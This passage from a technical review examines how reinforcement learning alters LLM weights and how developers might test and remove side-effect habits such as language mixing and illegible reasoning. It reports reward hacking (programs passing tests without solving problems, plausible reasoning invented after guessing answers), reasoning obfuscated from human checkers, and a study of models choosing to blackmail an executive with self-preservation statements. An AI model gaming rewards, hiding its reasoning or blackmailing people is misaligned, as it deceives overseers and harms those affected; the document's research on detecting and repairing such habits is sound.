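where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the output to movement in the directions being updated. A small change in output therefore means a small change in weights, unless the output hardly responds to those weights.

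The second gate affects the direction of the step. A step in a direction to which the output is sensitive reaches the KL limit quickly, so training can move further in less sensitive directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that in a pretrained model this steers the updates away from the principal directions. Their proofs show that a small enough step can't rotate the principal directions very far or change the singular values by much. However, the proofs cover only a single step, and they would hold for a small step in any direction. The claim that updates avoid the principal directions over thousands of steps therefore depends on measurements.

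The third gate is bfloat16 rounding. Where training pushes only weakly, the changes round away, and the remaining ones stand out as bands.

The measurements mostly support this account. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning barely rotated the strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably more. Measuring the sensitivity of individual weights would have taken too much computation, so as a proxy the researchers rebuilt each matrix of W0 from its strongest directions alone and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed weights with small values more often. Rounding alone would account for some of the extra changes to small weights, since changes to them take fewer steps to register.

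Zhu and colleagues also tried to show cause and effect. They rotated or shuffled the internal coordinates of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output, and then trained it. In those two layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level, while it stayed high in the other layers. This shows that the starting model's internal arrangement influences where the changes fall. But the experiment doesn't isolate the principal directions as the cause, because the rotation also altered the sizes of individual weights, which affected which changes were large enough to survive rounding.

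### Training only chosen weights

If the principal weights matter little to reinforcement learning, freezing them should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They chose the weights to train from W0 alone, before any reinforcement learning, and measured average accuracy in percent over four mathematics benchmarks:

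| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result at both points in training, and its KL divergence from the original model also grew most slowly. Training the non-principal and small weights came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps. However, training the principal half of the model scored only about 1.5 points below training the non-principal half, and training a random set of weights came within two points of full training. Much of the accuracy seems reachable by training quite different sets of weights.

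The tables omit the starting checkpoint's score, so readers can't calculate from them what share of the gain each run kept. The comparison also covers only accuracy and KL divergence, but the same design could test for side effects. If two sets of weights gave equal accuracy but different rates of reward hacking or gibberish, that would be direct evidence that a developer can get the accuracy without the side effects.

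Another experiment used adapters, which leave W0 frozen and train a small added matrix. The standard kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, which keeps the rank low. A variant, PiSSA, builds the adapter from the principal directions of W0. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and its training often collapsed early at higher learning rates.

### Very small updates

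In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how small an update can be and still deliver the accuracy. They kept only the strongest component, σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ, of each weight matrix's update in finished models, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to W0. On average, these rank-1 models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning needed many more components.

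This is consistent with the finding that updates have nearly full rank, since rank counts all nonzero components, however small. The abstract describes the 99% figure as a share of performance gains, but the main text defines it as one accuracy divided by another. If training raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, a repaired model at 79.2% would have 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 92% of the gain. The starting checkpoint would already have 87.5% of the trained model's accuracy.

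A related experiment in the same work shows that the ratio can be high even when much of the remaining improvement is missing. The strongest component tends to develop along a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers used checkpoints from the first 40% of a run to predict where it would end. With three different training algorithms, the predicted models had 95.5%, 95.9% and 99.9% of the fully trained model's average accuracy, but they closed 47%, 66% and 99% of the accuracy gap between the 40% point and the end of training.

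When Cai, Cao and colleagues tested the update's components one at a time, several of the larger ones after the first also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first did. Much of the update seems to repeat the same improvement in different directions. Removing the repeated parts might barely reduce accuracy, but it might also leave anything harmful in place.

Their main experiments measure accuracy, but the sample answers to one question also show a change in style. Asked about the area of a triangle, the starting checkpoint opened with "To solve this problem" and got the answer wrong. The fully trained model opened with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and got it right. The rank-1 model used the same chatty opening and also got it right. This is a single example of a harmless mannerism, but in this case the strongest component was enough to reproduce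 both the new style and the correct answer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, restricted the update from the beginning. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the new weights as

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions and values of the original matrix W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached 83%.

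Part of that 15-point gain may come from the set-up, because in a second experiment the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. The second experiment also used harder tests. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the average scores give these shares of the gain from full training:

| Model | Numbers trained | Starting average | Small update | Full training | Share of gain kept |
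|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

Training fewer than 400 numbers recovers at least 70% of the gain in all three models, and training 13 recovers about two-thirds of it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But a TinyLoRA update can change nearly every weight in the matrices it touches, because each trained number adjusts whole matrices. An update of 13 numbers could therefore look far larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero when measured by how many weights changed.

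TinyLoRA also works entirely through the strongest directions of W0, which full training tends to avoid. Both findings can be true, because unrestricted training need not use every direction that works. But TinyLoRA and a weight-editing method called Subspace-Aligned Rewiring are both evidence against the broader conclusion that the strongest directions are poorly suited to reinforcement learning.

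Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can work with such a small update because its useful signal is small. Four rollouts per question, each marked right or wrong, carry at most four bits of information, while supervised fine-tuning has to absorb the details of every example answer. If so, a very small update might leave less room for habits that arise by chance, such as stray foreign words. It seems less likely to prevent reward hacking, because a hack earns reward and is therefore part of the signal.

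Neither set of experiments shows whether small updates have fewer side effects, because they compare small and full updates only on mathematical accuracy, reward and answer length. Larger updates tended to produce longer answers, but they also earned more reward, so the extra length may have been useful. To find out, a developer would need to train updates of several sizes to the same accuracy and run the same tests for bad habits on each.

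### Changes in output and forgetting

One measurement predicts a particular kind of damage, the loss of earlier abilities, fairly well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and SFT at equal accuracy on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while those trained with SFT lost much more of it, especially when the new task was mathematics.

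The KL divergence on the new task accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. To test this further, the researchers trained small networks on a toy task. Shown a handwritten digit, a network could answer with any odd digit if it was odd, or any even digit if it was even. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. Here KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. Some networks forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others didn't forget even after large ones.

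Training on the model's own samples protected its earlier abilities. Rewarding a model's correct answers without penalising its wrong ones worked about as well as GRPO. A method that did penalise wrong answers, but took its examples from elsewhere, behaved like ordinary SFT. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of an RL-trained one matched reinforcement learning's balance between new accuracy and forgetting. That result is encouraging for filtered retraining, which adds a filter to the same procedure.

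Forgetting is only one side effect, and KL divergence is much less informative about rare new habits. The version that predicted forgetting best averages over answers drawn from the starting checkpoint, so it rises when the new model stops saying things the old one used to say. Suppose the starting checkpoint misreports its work in one answer out of 10,000 and the RL-trained model does so in one out of 100. This hundredfold increase adds only about 0.0095 to the KL divergence. If the new model also uses one of two harmless synonyms 90% of the time instead of 50%, that adds 0.51, more than fifty times as much.

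The claim that reinforcement learning moves many weights is therefore true in a weak sense, since changing even 14% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model changes almost a billion numbers. Much of that movement is probably unnecessary for accuracy, but it may be harmless, and the few directions that improve accuracy may also cause a bad habit. Counting the changed weights can't show which changes do harm. To find out, a developer has to alter the model and measure the habit again.

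## Testing whether a bad habit is needed for the accuracy

When reinforcement learning gives a model both higher accuracy and a bad habit, the habit may be a by-product, an aid or an exploit. Training reinforces a by-product only because it happens to accompany right answers. Without an aid, the model would solve fewer problems. An exploit is a form of reward hacking. The claim that one part of the weight update improves accuracy while another causes side effects is consistent with a by-product but not with an aid, because with an aid the same change does both.

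When the bad habit is an exploit, part of the measured gain is false, and a good repair should remove that part. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate on programming problems from 40% to 70%, but 10 of those 30 points come from programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. A repaired model that passes 60% by solving the problems has kept all of the real improvement, but by the usual formula it has kept only 67% of the gain.

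Some exploits are hard to see in the scores. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a model that guesses or retrieves an answer, then makes up plausible reasoning to put before it. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether or not the model reasoned its way there. Stricter grading of the answers wouldn't catch this, since the answers are right, so a developer would need new problems on which guessing fails. Other exploits are visible when two measurements diverge. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run with a reward model for helpfulness in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

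Strange reasoning text is a useful worked case because researchers have tried both removing it and penalising it.

### How training reinforces an accident

If four rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If a filler word appears in three of the correct rollouts and one of the wrong ones, its advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2. The update therefore makes the word more likely, even though it didn't help produce the correct answers.

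Chance alone would not steadily increase the word's frequency. If the word appears in four of the eight rollouts at random, its total is +2 or more in 24% of groups and −2 or less in another 24%. Its frequency can still drift up or down if nothing counteracts the random changes.

Useless text is more likely to become a lasting habit when it appears alongside something useful. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives the example of a model that accidentally repeats a word just after some good reasoning. When the attempt succeeds, training reinforces both, so the repetition tends to return whenever the model reasons that way. Meta's paper on its Code World Model similarly reports that gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in training, but could increase later, once some rollouts that contained it had succeeded.

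Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, followed a habit as it grew. They tested checkpoints from a GRPO run that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using mathematics problems in English:

| Training step | Responses mixing English and Chinese | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
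| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | none left |

Responses that mixed languages scored higher in the early checkpoints, so GRPO would have reinforced mixing whether it caused the higher scores or just accompanied them. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, but this is weak evidence. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, only nine of the responses at step 1,200 used a single language.

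### Six explanations for strange text

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning and some evidence that would tell them apart. "Spandrel" is a term from evolutionary biology for a feature that arose as a by-product, and "shards" are routines a model has learned for particular situations.

| Explanation | What the odd text does | Effect of removing or penalising it | Other signs to look for |
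|---|---|---|---|
| New language | Lets the model reason more efficiently | Accuracy falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
| Spandrels | Nothing; it accompanied success | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | The words have unusually little influence on other tokens |
| Context refresh | Breaks up a repetitive line of thought | Accuracy falls somewhat, or at least pass@k does | Odd words come in long blocks, and are rarer in models that can use tools |
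| Obfuscation | Hides the reasoning from people | No specific prediction | Odd words are more frequent where people are likely to check |
| Natural drift | Nothing; the language wandered | A penalty costs no accuracy | None given |
| Conflicting shards | Nothing; two routines interfere | No specific prediction | Odd words appear on unusual questions and don't increase greatly during training |

The odd text would aid the model's reasoning if it is a new language or a way to refresh the context. It would be a by-product if it comes from spandrels or drift, and probably also if it comes from conflicting shards, in which case stopping the interference might even improve accuracy. Obfuscation would be an exploit if training penalised suspicious reasoning, because the model would then earn reward by hiding that reasoning. 1a3orn doubts that obfuscation explains much, since it has no obvious cause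 unless training acts on the content of the chain of thought. Obfuscation also fits poorly with o3's behaviour, because o3 used its odd words more on science questions than in tests for scheming.

The new-language explanation often takes the form of a claim about compression. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers may penalise length, and a model might respond by packing more information into each token. An informal experiment tested this by measuring entropy, the average information per token:

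H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w. A text that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and a text that uses one word 70% of the time and three others 10% each has an entropy of 1.36 bits. The reasoning of a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy than that of a version tuned only to follow instructions. Compression should have the opposite effect, because a model that compresses its reasoning should use tokens more evenly, which raises entropy. In a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, the reasoning had markedly lower entropy than the model's ordinary answers or a base model's text.

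This is modest evidence against heavy compression. Entropy calculated from word frequencies ignores word order, so it gives only an upper limit on the information in the text. Training might also remove ornamental variety first, which would lower entropy, and compress the remaining language later, which would raise it. Checkpoints from a single run would show this fall and rise, but the experimenter found no suitable ones. The experimenter also measured whole chains of thought, so the result is weak evidence about the strange passages in particular.

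### Removing the text from a finished model

The direct test is to remove the odd text and see whether accuracy falls. In a 2025 paper on illegible chains of thought, Arun Jose had models answer from only the readable parts of their reasoning. He concluded that the models get some use out of the illegible parts.

This test is hard to interpret because removing the odd words makes the model continue from text it would not have written, and it may do worse for that reason alone. Jose raised the problem himself in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. He expected accuracy to fall a little if the words were removed, but thought it would be hard to tell whether the words had been useful or the unfamiliar text had disrupted the model.

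Some of the illegible text in Jose's experiments came from faulty server set-ups rather than from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated his test of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions, changing only the company whose servers ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. Jose accepted that the server faults had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thought his results for the Qwen models might be less affected, but was not confident. Before testing whether a habit is useful, a developer should therefore run the model on a second, independently configured server.

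Their exchange also showed that "useful" was ambiguous. Illegible reasoning may be better than no reasoning at that point and still be worse than readable reasoning. Deleting it tests only whether it is better than no reasoning. A developer planning a repair needs to know whether readable text would work as well, so a fairer test replaces the illegible passage with readable text. One way to compare them is to sample many chains of thought for each question and check the readable ones against the others. Jose had done this with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had studied o3 proposed another way, which was to train a model to rewrite drifted reasoning in ordinary language.

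There is good evidence that the source of the replacement matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models could blackmail an executive, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought. The researchers produced the rest by resampling the model from the point of insertion until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. The resampled sentences also changed the final decision far more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

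Macar and colleagues also found that a model often repeats an idea after an edit removes it. They therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain of thought, then measured the effect on the decision. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail, even though they looked like a motive. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

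The same method would also work for strange words. The developer would resample from the point where they first appear, keep the continuations that contain none, and compare their accuracy with that of unrestricted continuations. The developer has to make this comparison separately for each problem. Otherwise the continuations without strange words will come disproportionately from easy problems, and removing the habit will seem to improve accuracy.

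### Blocking a habit as the model writes

A developer can also prevent the habit from appearing. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. At each step, their software ruled out every token from the unwanted language. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, and they concluded that mixing can be a useful strategy. But on 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy.

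The drop on MATH500 may overstate the value of mixing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard restriction may itself reduce performance. A model can also reason much better in one language than in another. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 95% of the simplest logic puzzles in English but only 45% in Arabic. A model confined to its weaker language could lose accuracy even if switching had no value. This would fit the examination result, since questions of that type are common in Chinese training text and the model handled them better in Chinese.

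To see which language switches mattered, Li and colleagues forced or prevented a switch at one position at a time and let the model finish. At 87% of the nearly 12,000 positions in the MATH500 data, this made no difference to whether the answer was right. Switching corrected a wrong answer at 7.7% of positions and spoiled a right one at 5.6%. Changing any single word can change the rest of a solution, so some of these effects are probably chance. A control that changed words without changing the language would show how many. They also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help. Using it to allow or block switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the examination questions, though the gains varied a lot between test sets. If those gains are real, a developer could remove the harmful switches without losing the helpful ones.

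A habit that seems essential to accuracy can also be mostly unnecessary. Over the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an experiment that made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely as a model wrote. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The model could do without these words, but it may still have checked its work without using them.

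### Penalising the habit during training

All these tests act on a finished model that has already learned to reason with the habit, so they show only whether that model depends on it. Finding out whether a model could reach the same accuracy without the habit requires training that discourages it from the start.

DeepSeek-AI ran this test for language mixing. After the problems with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it added a language-consistency reward to the training of DeepSeek-R1, which also went through filtered retraining:

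language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek-AI added a language reward to the reward for a correct answer. The language reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so two foreign words in 200 give 0.99. To measure its effect on performance, DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward, while consistency stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on programming.

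For mathematics, this result differs from the 5.6-point drop that Li and colleagues found. The different models and problems may fully explain this. The timing may also matter, because a model penalized for a habit during training can learn other ways to reach the answer, which a finished model can't do when it suddenly loses the habit. The small drop in programming accuracy is the main evidence against natural drift as a complete explanation, since drift alone would not cause a drop. But this result comes from one fairly small model, and keeping the reasoning readable may reduce accuracy more in others.

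A penalty of the right size can separate useless habits from useful ones. Suppose a habit raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points. If a right answer earns 1, the habit adds 0.05 to the average reward per rollout, so it still raises the reward after a penalty of 0.02. A useless habit adds nothing, so even that penalty should gradually remove it. By raising the penalty in steps, a developer could estimate how much a habit adds. This works only over many groups of rollouts, because a useless habit can gain an advantage by chance in a single group. In the filler word example, cancelling that advantage would take a penalty of 0.5.

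GRPO complicates this test because it divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. If every rollout in a group is correct, rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the division scales even tiny differences up to full-sized advantages. A small penalty can therefore dominate the training signal on easy questions, and some of the resulting loss of accuracy may have nothing to do with losing the habit.

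A penalty can also swap one habit for another. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes a model that began to use the phrase "in accordance with" unusually often when trained with a flawed learned reward. The researchers suspected that suppressing particular words would lead the model to use others, or to adopt patterns harder to interpret. Jose similarly worries that a penalty could make reasoning look more readable without making the answer depend more on what it means. So after training with a penalty, the developer should rerun the tests for every habit, not just the penalised one.

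### Choosing what to do about a habit

A developer can combine these tests in the following order:

1. Regrade the RL-trained model's answers with a stricter check, and test it on new problems. Subtract any false gain before going further.
2. Ablate the habit, which means blocking it or resampling without it in the finished model. As a control, block equally common ordinary words. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76% without the odd words and to 78% in the control, the words themselves account for only about two of the four points.
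3. Penalise the habit in a new run from the starting checkpoint, and compare it with a run that has no penalty but is otherwise the same.
4. Compare the two costs.

| Cost of ablating the habit | Cost of penalising it | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | By-product | Remove it by the cheapest method |
| Large | Small | The finished model relies on it, but another model need not | Retrain without it |
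| Large | Large | Real aid | Keep it, or accept lower accuracy |
| Small | Large | It helped only during training, or the penalty disrupted training | Train with it and remove it afterwards |

The second row covers text that began as an accident and later became useful. 1a3orn suggests that odd words might start as spandrels, survive because they break up repetitive thinking, and eventually take on a role in the reasoning. Jose suggests more simply that meaningless words may give the model extra computation before it commits to the next step, since every token it writes involves another pass through its network. A developer can test this by replacing the odd words with the same number of neutral tokens, such as dots, preferably after a little training to make the dots familiar. If accuracy recovers, the model needed the extra computation rather than those particular words.

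Small costs are difficult to measure. With 500 problems, one answer to each and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two independent tests is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point cost would disappear in the noise. Testing both versions on the same problems and sampling several answers to each makes the comparison more precise. The penalty test also needs several training runs of each kind.

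If new runs from the starting checkpoint would take too much compute, researchers can instead continue training the RL-trained model for a short time with the penalty on. If accuracy dips and then recovers while the habit stays rare, the model relied on the habit but did not need it. A lasting drop is harder to interpret, because the run may be too short for the model to learn another way of reaching the answer.

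## Removing part of the weight update

If a model does not need a habit, the repair that takes the least compute is to edit the weights directly, removing the part of ΔW that causes the habit and keeping the rest, with no further training. This is the most direct test of the claim that a developer can separate the useful and harmful parts of ΔW. The edit's success depends on how much the direction that improves accuracy overlaps with the direction that strengthens the habit.

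### The cost of removing a habit

For this calculation, ΔW is one long list of numbers rather than a set of matrices. Let g be the gradient of accuracy, which points in the direction where accuracy rises fastest and has a length equal to the rate of the rise. For a small movement,

change in accuracy ≈ g·ΔW

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Let h be a direction of length 1 along which the habit grows stronger. Then h·ΔW is the distance that training moved the model towards the habit. Removing that component leaves

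ΔW′ = ΔW − (h·ΔW)h

and lowers accuracy by about

(h·ΔW)(g·h)

The removal loses no accuracy if g and h are perpendicular, because g·h is then zero. For example, in a model with only two weights, an update ΔW = (2, 1) and a gradient g = (1, 0) give an accuracy gain of 2 units. If h = (0, 1), the edited update is (2, 0), which keeps the whole gain. If h = (0.6, 0.8), then h·ΔW is 2 and g·h is 0.6, so the removal reduces the gain by 1.2 units. The edited update is then (0.8, −0.6), which keeps 0.8 units, or 40% of the gain.

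Even in the second case, the developer could in principle recover the rest of the accuracy gain by multiplying the edited update by 2.5. This gives (2, −1.5), which has the full gain and no movement along h. By this estimate, accuracy and habit are inseparable only if g and h point in exactly the same direction. But (2, −1.5) moves the second weight the opposite way from training, and the estimate may be poor there. It treats accuracy as a straight-line function of the weights, which is reasonable for a small step but doubtful for an update built up over thousands of steps.

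In Mistral's model, reward and answer length rose along the same direction in weight space. Two directions chosen at random in a model with billions of weights are almost perpendicular, but the directions that affect accuracy and habits aren't random.

### Scaling the whole update

The simplest edit needs no knowledge of g or h. The developer multiplies the whole update by a number α:

W(α) = W0 + αΔW

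An α of 0 gives the starting checkpoint, an α of 1 gives the RL-trained model, and using a value in between is called interpolation. Interpolation helps only when accuracy rises early along this path and the side effect appears late. For example, if the share of the gain kept is 1 − (1 − α)² and the share of the side effect left is α², an α of 0.5 keeps 75% of the gain and only 25% of the side effect. If both changed linearly with α, interpolation would keep the same share of each, so an α of 0.5 would keep half of the gain and half of the side effect.

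There is some reason to expect this pattern. In the Qwen2.5-7B run that Yue and colleagues followed, the first 150 steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and little of the loss in pass@256. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites work in which a model's weights changed almost linearly during RLVR. If that is generally true, scaling down the update should produce a model similar to an earlier checkpoint, which would be useful to a developer who didn't save one.

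Interpolation has been tested on an older kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well on a model of human preferences. RLHF can make a model forget abilities it learned earlier, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a pronounced tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. Among a wide range of methods, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between preference scores and forgetting. Averaging different layers gave very different trade-offs, so the researchers developed a version with a separate ratio for each group of layers. They also extended the tests to Mistral-7B.

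Interpolation is well suited to reversing forgetting, because the starting checkpoint still has the lost ability and moving the weights towards that checkpoint should restore some of it. A newly learned exploit may behave differently. If a model hacks a test whenever it recognises the opportunity, a smaller update might leave the hack intact until α is so low that the accuracy gain is lost too. Interpolation takes little compute, so the developer can check this by making nine models, with α from 0.1 to 0.9, and running the accuracy and habit tests on each.

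Some later work instead uses an α above 1. According to *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, researchers have extended the weight changes from part of a run to avoid training further. This could also strengthen any habit that was growing in the same direction, so a developer who tries it should repeat the habit tests.

### Subtracting a learned direction

To be more selective than interpolation, the developer needs an estimate of h. One way to get it is to fine-tune two copies of the RL-trained model on answers to the same questions. One set of answers displays the habit and the other doesn't, but they match as closely as possible in correctness, length and topic. The difference between the resulting weights gives the direction:

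h = (W_with − W_without) / length of (W_with − W_without)

The contrast matters because fine-tuning teaches much besides the habit. Suppose two weights change by (0.3, 0.2) in the copy trained with the habit and by (0.3, −0.2) in the other. The shared change of 0.3 might reflect the format of the questions. Subtracting the second update from the first cancels it and leaves (0, 0.4), a change in the second weight only.

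The developer then edits the RL-trained model:

W_edited = W_RL − λh

and chooses the strength λ by testing. Setting λ to h·ΔW removes exactly the movement that reinforcement learning made along h, as in the two-weight example. A larger λ pushes the model past the starting checkpoint's position along h, and may suppress a habit that the checkpoint already had. To first order, accuracy falls by λ(g·h) in either case.

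However, h shows how supervised fine-tuning produces the habit, and reinforcement learning may have produced it by changing different weights. The developer can check this by calculating h·ΔW. If it is close to zero, reinforcement learning barely moved the model along h, and subtracting h would suppress the habit without undoing the change that caused it. The edit might then work on ordinary prompts but fail on unusual ones.

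The examples can also be poorly matched. If the answers with the habit are wrong more often than those without it, h will partly point from correct answers to wrong ones, and subtracting it may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the habit. A useful control is to learn a second direction from two harmless styles, such as British and American spelling, and subtract it at the same strength. Any accuracy lost in the control comes simply from disturbing the weights.

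### Subspace-Aligned Rewiring

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, proposed an edit that needs no examples of a habit. Their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), keeps a small part of ΔW that fits the structure of W0 and discards everything else. For each weight matrix, the published algorithm has six lines:

1. Decompose W0 into its singular directions, and keep the k strongest output directions (U) and input directions (V).
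2. Subtract W0 from W_RL to get ΔW.
3. Decompose ΔW in the same way and keep its k strongest components, ΔW_k.
4. Calculate M = Uᵀ ΔW_k V, which expresses the reduced update in terms of the directions of W0.
5. Convert it back into an ordinary weight change, ΔW* = U M Vᵀ. Anything in ΔW_k that U and V can't express disappears here.
6. Add ΔW* to W0.

An entry on the diagonal of M changes the strength of W0's existing connection between an input direction and its matching output direction. An entry off the diagonal connects an input direction to a different output direction. Zhang and colleagues call this rewiring and regard the directions as existing skills that reinforcement learning connects in new ways. They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that detects the side lengths and the angle of a triangle separately, and learns to send both signals to the formula for the triangle's area.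 They did not identify such directions in a real model.

They applied the edit to the attention and feed-forward matrices and kept the starting checkpoint's values for everything else. They stored the edited weights in a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, because rounding could distort such a small update. The next table gives average accuracy in percent on two years of AIME problems, with 32 answers per problem. The shares of the gain kept are calculated from the published scores.

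| Model | Rank kept | Test | Start | After RL | After SAR | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1% | AIME 2024 | 31.67 | 40.31 | 40.21 | 99% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1% | AIME 2025 | 23.96 | 29.58 | 28.96 | 89% |
| Polaris-4B | 10% | AIME 2024 | 72.50 | 78.75 | 78.02 | 88% |
| Polaris-4B | 10% | AIME 2025 | 63.44 | 75.21 | 72.21 | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | AIME 2024 | 22.08 | 50.21 | 49.02 | 96% |
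| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | AIME 2025 | 19.58 | 36.88 | 36.56 | 98% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | AIME 2024 | 74.48 | 79.56 | 78.88 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | AIME 2025 | 70.83 | 75.76 | 75.12 | 87% |

On AIME 2024, with 30 problems and 32 answers to each, the RL-trained DeepScaleR model gave 387 correct answers out of 960 and the edited one gave 386. The abstract's claim that SAR preserves over 99% of performance compares the models' total accuracies. Measured by the share of the gain from RL that is kept, the 32B model preserves 87% on both tests. These shares may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several ranks and reported the smallest one that matched the RL-trained model. A developer could avoid this by choosing the rank on one set of problems and reporting the result on another.

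### What the controls add

Zhang and colleagues compared SAR with several variants on DeepScaleR and AIME 2024, all with the same 1% budget:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of gain kept | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.67% | 0% | 24 of 30 |
| RL-trained model | 40.31% | 100% | 23 of 30 |
| SAR | 40.21% | 99% | 23 of 30 |
| Random directions instead of those of W0 | 36.67% | 58% | 24 of 30 |
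| Off-diagonal entries of M only | 38.54% | 80% | 22 of 30 |
| Diagonal entries of M only | 30.73% | −11% | 24 of 30 |

Random directions kept 58% of the gain, so that is the fair baseline for SAR's 99%. The poor result from keeping only the diagonal entries is weak evidence for the rewiring theory, because this variant discarded almost the whole update. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has 1,000 diagonal entries and 999,000 others.

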